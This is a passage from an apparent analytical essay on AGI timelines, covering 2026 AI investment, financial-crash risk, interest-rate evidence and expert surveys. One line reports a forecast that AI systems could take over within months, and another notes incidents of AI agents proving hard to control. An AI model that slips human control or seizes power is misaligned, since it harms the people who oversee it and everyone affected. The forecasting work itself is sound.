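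Energy prices can rise for reasons that also affect research, such as a change in government policy. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn avoided this problem in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) by studying drugs. As the baby-boom generation aged, the American market for drugs used by young people shrank and the market for drugs used by middle-aged people grew. Drug companies had no influence on these changes. When the potential market for a type of drug grew by 1%, the number of new drugs of that type rose by 4–6%.

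In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015), Pierre Dubois and colleagues used data from several countries and found a much smaller effect, about 0.23% more new drugs for a 1% larger market. The two estimates differ about twentyfold, so the evidence shows the direction of the effect much more clearly than its size.

The closest evidence on automation comes from makers of industrial machinery. In *Induced Automation*, Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous and colleagues (2021) compared companies whose customers' labour costs changed differently because they sold to different countries. Companies filed 2–5% more automation patents when low-skilled wages in their markets rose by 1%, but their other patents did not respond in the same way.

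Companies respond less to distant rewards. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found that companies run fewer trials of treatments for cancers that patients survive longer. Those trials take more time, which leaves less time to sell the drug under patent.

All these studies cover fields where inventors already knew how to make progress. Higher rewards led to more heat pumps, drugs and industrial machines, but AGI is a single goal of unknown difficulty. The studies are therefore much stronger evidence that money will be invested in automation than that this investment will produce AGI.

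### Spending and revenue in 2026

Companies are investing heavily in AI. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to invest $720–740 billion in the whole year, mostly in data centres and their chips. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add Oracle, which planned to spend $65 billion. The total is about $790 billion, or about 2.5% of US output.

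The table compares this with earlier projects. A 2009 comparison by Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service is the source for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo Moon programme. The telecommunications figure is from Wachter and Wachter, and the railway figure is economic historians' usual estimate.

| Investment | Time of peak | Share of national output at peak |
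|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1940s | 0.4% |
| Apollo programme | 1960s | 0.4% |
| US telecommunications | late 1990s | 1.5% |
| Five largest AI investors | 2026, still rising | 2.5% |
| British railways | 1847 | about 7% |

The AI figure is somewhat too high for a fair comparison. The five companies were already investing $155 billion in 2022, partly in warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. They also build data centres around the world, so dividing by US output alone exaggerates the share. Their spending is well under 1% of world output. Even if we subtract the 2022 amount, the remainder is about 2% of US output, five times Apollo's peak share.

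AI developers' revenue is small relative to world labour income but growing fast. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, thirteen times as much as a year earlier (AP, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). Its net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment. The company also returned to an operating loss (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Stewart puts annualised revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI and about $11 billion for six leading Chinese developers combined. The total of $116 billion is about 0.2% of world labour income.

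If companies spend $790 billion on data centres every year, AI will eventually have to earn about $1 trillion a year after running costs to justify the investment. This assumes that data centres last five years and investors want a 10% return. Each year's spending must then bring in about $210 billion a year, and companies will eventually have five years' worth of data centres in use at once. The $1 trillion is nine times the developers' current revenue, although cloud companies also earn money from AI in other ways.

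But $1 trillion is less than 2% of world labour income, so investors can justify current spending by expecting AI to do a few per cent of the world's work. The boom shows that they expect AI to be very useful, but not that they expect it to be transformative.

Wachter and Wachter draw a stronger conclusion from similar reasoning. They assume that companies expect at least to break even, and calculate that the AI sector must become about 2.7 times more productive for their planned investment to pay off. This alone would add about 5 percentage points to total economic growth by 2030, and further jumps in productivity could add as much as 58 points. These estimates are only as reliable as the companies' judgement that the investment will pay off.

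The new data centres could run a huge number of AI agents. Stewart cites an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027, running the most advanced models, could supply as many working hours as 140–720 million full-time employees. Nobody knows whether there will be demand for that much work, since current models can't replace a whole worker.

Even a very strong incentive raises the estimates based on years of effort only slightly. As calculated earlier, paying for a hundred times more computing power than expected would add about three percentage points to the chance of AGI by 2100.

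### What a crash would change

Companies are borrowing heavily to pay for the AI boom. The Bank of England estimates that bond sales by the largest cloud companies will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that these companies' potential exposure is just over $4 trillion, counting existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans.

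The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's own chips. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. The Bank says these connections make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others.

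Investors are already nervous. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $500 billion of market value in one day in October, even though revenue at its cloud business had more than doubled. Over the past year, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in. Anthropic has promised to spend $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, though only $70 billion is due in the next twelve months.

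An AI market crash could bankrupt developers, make borrowing more expensive and delay large training runs by years. But automating labour would be just as valuable, and engineers would still know how to build AI systems. British railway shares lost more than half their value after 1845, but the network grew from about 2,400 miles that year to about 6,000 in 1850, as companies finished lines they had already started. AI investment would leave less of lasting value than the railways did, because chips become outdated within a few years, though the buildings and power connections would remain useful for much longer.

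A crash would therefore matter much more for a forecast about 2035 than for one about 2100. If a crash permanently cut the largest affordable training run to a tenth of its expected size, the chance of AGI by 2100 would fall from 18% to between 16% and 17% in the version of the effort estimate that counts computing power.

### Valuable goals that money has not reached

People have wanted to automate work for centuries, so the incentive alone can't explain why they would succeed in this century rather than another. Automating work would already have been enormously valuable in the 1970s, when governments cut funding for AI because its progress had disappointed them. In other fields, too, valuable goals have gone unachieved for a long time.

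Physicists have been trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion since the 1950s. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser energy at a fuel pellet and got 3.15 megajoules out. But the lasers had drawn around 300 megajoules from the grid, and no fusion plant yet sells power.

Fusion is only a partial test of the incentive argument, because governments never spent as much on it as its supporters asked for. A 1976 US government plan projected a demonstration reactor by about 1990 with the most generous funding, but possibly none at all if budgets stayed level. Budgets later fell below even that level. The commercial incentive was also weaker than the size of the world's electricity bill suggests, because fusion is worth only what it would save compared with gas, nuclear fission, wind and solar power.

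The gap between value and results is even larger for treatments that slow ageing. *The Economic Value of Targeting Aging* (Andrew Scott, Martin Ellison and David Sinclair, 2021) estimates that slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion. Yet no treatment has been shown to slow ageing in people. A trial that measured how long healthy people live could outlast the 20-year patent on the drug it was testing. Regulators also usually approve drugs for particular diseases, and they do not classify ageing as a disease.

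Early solar panels were far too expensive for ordinary electricity, but they were worth buying for satellites and later for remote buildings. Those sales paid for improvements, which made panels cheap enough for more uses. Engineers could also test new designs quickly. A fusion reactor that produces slightly too little energy has no such customers, and neither does a drug that might slow ageing but hasn't completed its trials.

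AI has so far been more like solar power than fusion. Partly capable systems earn money, developers can test many changes within days or weeks, and computing power keeps getting cheaper. This is a good reason to expect investors to persist longer than they did with fusion. But such differences are easy to pick out after seeing which technologies succeeded. AI also resembles fusion in one important way, in that nobody knows how much work remains. Physical jobs may also progress more slowly, because testing robots takes longer than testing software.

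### Incentives to slow automation down

People who would lose from automation have often delayed it. American dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts went on strike in October 2024 and won a six-year contract that keeps out fully automated machinery. About a fifth of American workers hold an occupational licence, and professional bodies can use licensing rules to stop machines from doing the work. These protections are strongest within one country, and Rotterdam and several Chinese ports had already automated much of the work that the dockworkers were defending.

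Public opposition can hold back a whole industry. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9% today. Accidents, stricter rules and local protests contributed, but so did high costs and cheap gas. Governments also have a financial reason to be cautious about automation, because rich countries raise about half of their tax revenue from wages and social security contributions. They could tax the owners of machines instead, but they would have to change their tax systems first.

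Fear of losing control differs from other incentives because it can affect the people who would profit from automation. The Bank of England notes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents. An agent that damages a customer's systems costs its developer money, so companies have a reason to make their products safer. They have less reason to give up a profitable system to avoid a small risk to everyone, since they would lose all of the profit but bear only a small part of the risk, and a competitor might build the system anyway.

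Like regulation, such opposition would have to last for decades in nearly every country to prevent transformative AI this century. A deliberate international halt might prevent it, but workers, professions and governments pursuing their ordinary interests probably would not.

### Interest rates as a forecast

If investors expect AI to transform the economy soon, that should affect the price of borrowing. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) are the best place to look for this effect.

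People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save and more reason to borrow against their future income. With fewer savers and more borrowers, interest rates rise. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so rates should rise in that case too. For growth, the relationship is

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* measures how much people prefer consumption now to consumption later, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. The last term, *σ*, measures how willing people are to shift consumption from one year to another in response to interest rates.

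Chow and colleagues set *ρ* to 1% and *σ* to 1. If consumption grows by 1% a year, the real interest rate is 1% + 1%, or 2%, close to what rich countries paid at the time. If consumption grows by 30%, the rate is 31%. In their data from inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters, real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth.

In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or investors were badly mistaken.

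This is a good test of whether investors are confident that transformative AI is coming soon, but a poor test of whether they give it a smaller probability. Suppose there is a 90% chance that growth stays at 1% and a 10% chance that it jumps to 30% after 20 years. If it jumps, people in year 30 will be about 17 times richer than today, so an extra dollar will mean little to them. With Chow and colleagues' values for *ρ* and *σ*, the 10% chance lowers the price of a bond that pays out in 30 years by only about 9%, which adds about 0.3 percentage points to its yearly interest rate. A 50% chance of the same jump would add 2 points.

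The central estimate based on years of effort was a 6% chance of AGI by 2050. Even if AGI always led to explosive growth, that probability would add only about 0.2 percentage points to interest rates, too little to distinguish from everything else that affects them. Low rates in 2023 were therefore evidence against confident predictions of AGI within a couple of decades, but they barely counted against the general arguments.

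### Why rates might not rise with growth

Real interest rates have since risen. The rate on 30-year US government bonds was around 3% in August 2026, near an 18-year high, according to Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk*. In Chow and colleagues' formula, 3% corresponds to consumption growth of 2% a year, the long-run American trend. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*.

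The recent rise may also have little to do with expected future wealth. Investors told Reuters that heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments was a leading cause, because lenders demand more interest when there are more bonds to buy. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) quote a similar view from the Federal Reserve, that AI investment raises interest rates by increasing the demand for capital. Borrowing and investment could have these effects even if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

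Other economists doubt that expected growth has to raise interest rates. Chow and colleagues themselves acknowledge several exceptions. People may save more if AI makes the future much more uncertain, and even very rich people may value extra money highly if AI creates desirable new goods. A post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects that economic growth "is not really one thing".

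Uncertainty about growth can have a large effect on interest rates. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-term growth averages about 7% a year. The simple formula would give a real interest rate of 8% for that growth rate, but growth in the model is so unpredictable that safe interest rates rise by only about half a percentage point.

AI's effect on interest rates also depends on who gains from it. If AI enriches shareholders and threatens everyone else's wages, worried workers may put more of their savings into safe bonds, which lowers the interest governments have to pay. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In the model of Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households instead compete to own as much wealth as possible before AI arrives,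 which pushes interest rates up well before any breakthrough.

These models make it hard to conclude much from the level of interest rates. Under different reasonable assumptions, the same expectations about AI can raise rates, lower them or leave them almost unchanged.

### Bond yields around model releases

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how interest rates change when investors receive news about AI. The first version of their paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), compared US bond yields 15 trading days before each major model release in 2023 and 2024 with yields 15 trading days after it. To check whether the changes could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates.

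Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average, a change rarely matched on random dates. Yields moved down more consistently than usual around the releases, but the movements were no larger than usual. This surprised Andrews and Farboodi, who had expected important news to cause unusually large movements in either direction.

The newer version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields again fell, by more than 0.10 points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi counted a release as good news about AI progress if the median forecast for general AI on the forecasting website Metaculus moved earlier around that date, and as bad news if it moved later. The fall in yields was concentrated around the good news.

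This is the reverse of what the simple formula predicts. Taken literally, it would mean that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. That would be an odd way for investors to react to faster AI progress.

Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether falling yields mean that investors expect less growth. They suggest that good news about AI improves the government's expected finances, which makes its bonds safer and lets it borrow more cheaply. Worried workers buying safe assets would also lower yields. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can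 download.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but acknowledge that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Their conclusion seems too strong, since investors might react the same way to a technology that merely improved government finances or shifted income from workers to shareholders. The results are better evidence that interest rates are an unreliable measure of expected growth from AI. We also can't learn much from bonds about the later part of the century, because few governments sell any that mature more than 30 years from now.

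## What AI researchers and forecasters expect

Since 2012, several groups have surveyed AI researchers, experienced forecasters and employees of AI companies about when machines will be able to do people's work. The most widely quoted answers imply a roughly 80% chance that they will be able to by 2100.

That is far above the 17% estimate based on years of effort, partly because the respondents know a great deal about current AI systems. The weight their answers deserve depends on how the questions were worded, who chose to respond, and whether anyone can forecast such an event decades ahead.

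### How the largest survey works

AI Impacts sends its survey, ESPAI, to people who have recently published AI research. According to its *FAQ* on methods, it invited about 20,000 authors from five conferences and one journal in 2023, and about 15% took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received about $50 each.

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two questions about when HLMI would arrive. Half estimated how many years it would take for the chance that HLMI had arrived to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years.

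Either way, each respondent supplies three points. For example, a researcher might give a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. Grace and colleagues fit a curve, called a gamma distribution, to each respondent's points and use it to get a probability for every year. They then average these probabilities across respondents, year by year. If three respondents' probabilities for 2050 are 5%, 40% and 90%, the average is 45%. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

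A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it can't always match a respondent's three answers exactly. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows some bad fits, including one where the respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match every answer exactly, the averages barely changed.

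### The dates since 2016

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts also widened the 2023 survey from two publication venues to six, but respondents from the new venues answered similarly to the others, so the wider pool does not explain the change. AI Impacts' report on a further round in 2024, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

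Other surveys from before 2022 also gave dates around the middle of the century. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that 72 of the poll's 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI. People who work on building AGI probably expect it sooner than other researchers do.

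In late 2019, another survey put the date for a 50% chance at 2060. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that among people who had also answered in 2016, the combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, but researchers have not steadily moved their dates earlier.

For estimating the chance of these outcomes this century, the whole probability curve matters more than the year it reaches 50%. In Adamczewski's calculation, the average 2023 forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reaches 80% in 2110, so the chance by 2100 is a little under 80%. The chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2100 is a little under 50%.

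HLMI might also take time to transform the world. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 20% chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after HLMI, and an 80% chance after thirty years. Interpolating on the average curve gives about a 60% chance that HLMI arrives by 2070, thirty years before 2100. Researchers' answers therefore imply about a 48% chance (60% × 80%) of dramatically faster technological progress by 2100, and somewhat more if we include HLMI that arrives after 2070.

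### Why similar questions give different dates

The 2023 dates for HLMI and FAOL are 69 years apart, and it also matters whether respondents name years or probabilities. These are the median answers before any curve fitting, from Adamczewski's reanalysis:

| | HLMI (tasks) | FAOL (occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
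| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The typical respondent who named years expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, while the typical respondent who named probabilities put the chance over that period at only 30%. After curve fitting, forecasts from the half who named years reached 50% at 17 years, and those from the other half at 34. Sarma and colleagues say such framing effects can move dates by 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the 17-year gap here.

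The same thing happens with a single familiar job. When AI Impacts asked people for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When it asked other people for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. Many people evidently have no settled probability in mind beforehand, and the years or percentages in the question influence their answers.

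The gap between tasks and occupations is harder to explain. Only the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so respondents who feared a war or a ban might have given later dates for full automation of labor (FAOL). But this can't account for most of the gap. To lower a 30% chance within 20 years to 2%, respondents would have to think a major disruption more than 90% likely.

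The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They had therefore already spent several minutes thinking about difficult cases. Respondents who are asked about "every task" without this preparation may think of typical tasks, although the definition includes the hardest ones.

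If that is right, the FAOL answers follow the literal definition more closely, and 2047 is too early for machines that can do everything. But 2116 isn't necessarily the better forecast, because people who have just been thinking about the hardest jobs may give too much weight to the obstacles. AI could also transform the world long before it can do the last few tasks, so an HLMI date that ignores those tasks may be a better estimate of when that transformation will happen.

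### Combining the answers

Adamczewski treats the two questions as asking about the same event and combines the answers. In the resulting curve, the chance that it will be feasible to automate all tasks or occupations is 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates instead of a single year, because a single year hides how uncertain the respondents were.

Adamczewski is moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement. Combining them prevents people from quoting whichever date suits them, and he found that writers had reported the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date. But if respondents had a different event in mind for each question, the combined curve describes neither event.

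He also takes the median of respondents' probabilities in each year instead of the average, and has very low confidence that this is better. The choice matters because the answers are spread out. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, many respondents' curves are close to 0% and many others are close to 100%. An average of about 50% in 2116 mainly reflects disagreement between two large groups, so it is a poor guide to what a typical researcher expects.

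A third method, the geometric mean of the odds, is more sensitive to extreme answers. For two forecasters, it is the square root of their odds multiplied together. Suppose one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%. Their average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of their odds, converted back to a probability, is 3.2%. If the second forecaster's answer drops to 0.1%, a tenth of what it was, the average only drops to 5.05%, while the geometric mean drops to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't apply this method to the survey because many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100%, and a single one would determine the result. Averaging avoids this problem because the result barely depends on how extreme those answers are.

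These choices affect the forecast for the century less than they affect the year in which the probability reaches 50%. That year is 2047 for HLMI and 2073 for the combined curve, but both curves are a little below 80% in 2100. The disagreement among respondents is more troubling. The middle half gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103, so a quarter of all respondents thought full automation by 2103 had at most a 25% chance.

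### People who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers invited in 2023 did not take part. A reader of Grace's forum summary of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), suspects that researchers who are not worried about AI were less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently. The reader was discussing questions about risk, but the same problem could affect forecasts of when HLMI will arrive, because someone who thinks it is centuries away has little reason to spend 15 minutes forecasting it.

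AI Impacts has fairly good evidence against a large bias of this kind. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few quit because they disapproved of the questions. The organisers also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not responded, and found that women, who made up about a tenth of those invited, were about two-thirds as likely as the average person to answer. Even if women's probabilities were 20 points lower than men's, correcting for this would change the overall average by less than one point. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to answer, and those who did expected HLMI earlier than other respondents, so correcting for this would make the forecasts slightly earlier.

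Some people refuse to respond because of their opinions. A very small informal poll suggested they might be about 10% of non-respondents. If all of them gave HLMI no chance by 2047, and everyone else invited averaged 50%, the overall figure would be about 46%.

These checks can't detect a difference of opinion between respondents and non-respondents that is unrelated to gender or where they studied. If non-respondents' probabilities were 10 points lower on average, the true figure for all researchers would be 8.5 points lower than the survey's, because non-respondents make up 85% of the total. That error would be noticeable, but smaller than the difference between asking about tasks and asking about occupations.

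### The LEAP panel in spring 2026

The LEAP survey is more recent and includes a wider range of people. Its experts are AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters answer the same questions. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the organisers asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert said 80%.

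The organisers then asked when this would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80% and a median year of 2047.

We multiply by 80% to get the overall chance by each year. The last column converts the results to yearly chances, starting from the beginning of 2027.

| By the end of | Chance of AGI | Yearly chance since the row above |
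|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 1.7% |
| 2050 | 40% | 2.6% |
| 2065 | 60% | 2.7% |
| 2099 | 80% | 2.0% |

The experts' yearly chance is therefore six to ten times the 0.27% (1/370) that Davidson's formula gives with its central first-trial probability. It is also surprisingly steady. Although the median year is 2050, the chance that AGI will exist by then is only about 40%. It reaches 50% around 2057.

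The table multiplies medians, and the result can differ from the median of the panellists' overall probabilities. Suppose three panellists give AGI a 20%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of arriving by 2050. The product of the medians is 40%, but the panellists' overall probabilities for 2050 are 18%, 40% and 9.5%, with a median of 18%. The two figures match if the panellists most confident of AGI also expect it soonest, because the same panellist is then in the middle on both questions. That seems much more likely than the opposite, so the table is probably a fair approximation.

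Slow adoption would reduce these chances, but proportionally less than it reduced the estimate based on years of effort. If AGI takes 45 years to transform the economy, it has to arrive by 2055 to do so by 2100, and the probability of that is about 48% on the panel's figures. With a 20-year delay, the chance of transformative effects by 2100 is about 70%.

The LEAP panel's 50% date for AGI is about 2057, ten years later than the one AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. It should be earlier, because LEAP's AGI is easier to achieve than HLMI (it leaves out physical work and is allowed to cost more than human labour) and because the panel answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress.

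The difference may be partly because economists and policy researchers are more cautious than people who publish AI research. The panel was also forecasting its own future opinion, and half of its members might not agree that AGI exists until some time after it does. But the comparison suggests that question wording and the choice of respondents can produce differences of ten years between surveys.

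### How large an effect the panel expects

LEAP also asked about AI's effects, using the statistician Nate Silver's scale of technologies' impact on society. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (a technology of the century), agriculture at level 9 (a technology of the millennium), and the rise of humans at level 10.

On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will be at level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10. Superforecasters' averages were almost the same, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Levels 9 and 10 are close to the definition of transformative AI, and adding their probabilities gives a chance of transformative AI by 2040 of about 35% for experts and 32% for superforecasters.

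Those numbers are hard to reconcile with a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. AI could transform the world without meeting the panel's definition of AGI, but that probably explains only part of the difference. The 35% is also an average, which a minority of very confident experts can raise, while the 20% comes from medians.

The organisers had asked the same question about impact in the summer of 2025, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. Over the nine months between, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The outcome that superforecasters most often chose as likeliest shifted from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by spring 2026.

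The panel's forecasts shifted upward, but most individuals changed little. About 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

An earlier LEAP result is in dispute. *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel's first results, reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer, independently develops cures for cancer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. A reader who checked the underlying report thinks the post may have seriously misreported the answers. The later survey also gives some reason to doubt the 23% figure. AI that could do all this would be close to AGI, and it would be odd for experts to give it a 23% chance by 2030 when asked in 2025, then become more optimistic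 about AI and give AGI only a 20% chance by 2039.

### Shorter forecasts in 2026

Some other groups expect AGI much sooner. According to Sarma and colleagues, the expected wait on the forecasting website Metaculus had fallen from 50 years to about five as of 2025, even for questions that require robots to pass physical tests. That puts AGI around 2030, two decades earlier than LEAP's median. People on Metaculus choose which questions to answer, so those who forecast AGI are probably more interested in it than the average forecaster.

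In autumn 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded by bringing their forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher" forward to 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI. Previously, the earliest forecast among them was from Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

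Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists others who changed their forecasts after METR's report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics. These forecasts come from people who publish their views on AI and attract attention when they change them, so they are a poor guide to what the average expert thinks. They are also inside-view forecasts, which depend on particular measurements of AI research.

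Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and the ESPAI question about HLMI is based on a similar assumption. A slowdown is no longer a remote possibility. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in an autumn 2026 survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Researchers' preferences don't decide policy, but anyone who thinks governments may act on them should expect AGI somewhat later than these forecasts imply. For example, a 20% chance of a halt that lasts past 2100 would reduce an 80% chance of HLMI by then to 64%.

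People inside AI companies expect faster progress than people outside. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed Anthropic's staff and American adults. They found that 91% of the staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff also think that by then AI could handle four-fifths or more of the work they do now, compared with 5% of American workers.

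The difference may reflect what staff have seen. In the same survey, 59% of them said AI cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. Software engineering, which is common at an AI company, is among the work AI does best, so staff may be right about their own jobs and still overestimate progress in nursing or construction. People who expect AI to advance quickly are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and its staff profit if AI does advance quickly.

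Leading researchers are similarly divided. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 of them in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the largest AI companies. But 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems most capable of AI research for internal use. If they are right, only the people with the most to gain will see the best evidence, and outsiders will have to forecast without it.

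### What the respondents are experts in

AI researchers know what their systems can do and which methods have recently worked, but a forecast for 2070 also depends on the supply of chips and electricity, the cost of robots, wars, laws and whether investors keep paying. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of these other factors. AI Impacts recommends treating the answers as rough estimates.

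Researchers know most about their own specialities, and the survey includes a question about those. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) explains that the designers of the 2016 survey included questions about recent progress so that they could extrapolate from it. Respondents say how far their area has moved towards human-level performance since they began working in it. An area that has covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another twenty at the same pace. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave when asked directly about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

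Two errors in the projection make the agreement less reassuring. Since 19 years is the median, about half of the areas would take longer, and HLMI requires even the slowest to reach human level, so the projected date is too early. The projection also assumes a constant pace, but 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and only 17% said the first half. Faster progress would make the projected date too late, and nobody knows which error is larger.

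AI experts disagree about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive more than we would expect if expertise in AI were enough to forecast it. In all three surveys from 2016 to 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave much earlier dates than those who took it in North America, although both groups publish at the same conferences. Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

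Superforecasters have demonstrated their skill mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years. This record shows that they are good at finding relevant information and avoiding overconfidence, but it provides much less evidence about forecasts for 2050, because hardly anyone has made enough forecasts over such long periods to measure skill. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field. In the shorter-term predictions that have resolved, researchers and superforecasters have often underestimated AI.

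### How many independent opinions there are

The average of many guesses is usually better than a single guess, because errors in different directions cancel out. Errors that people share do not cancel. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of *r*, then *n* respondents are worth as much as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

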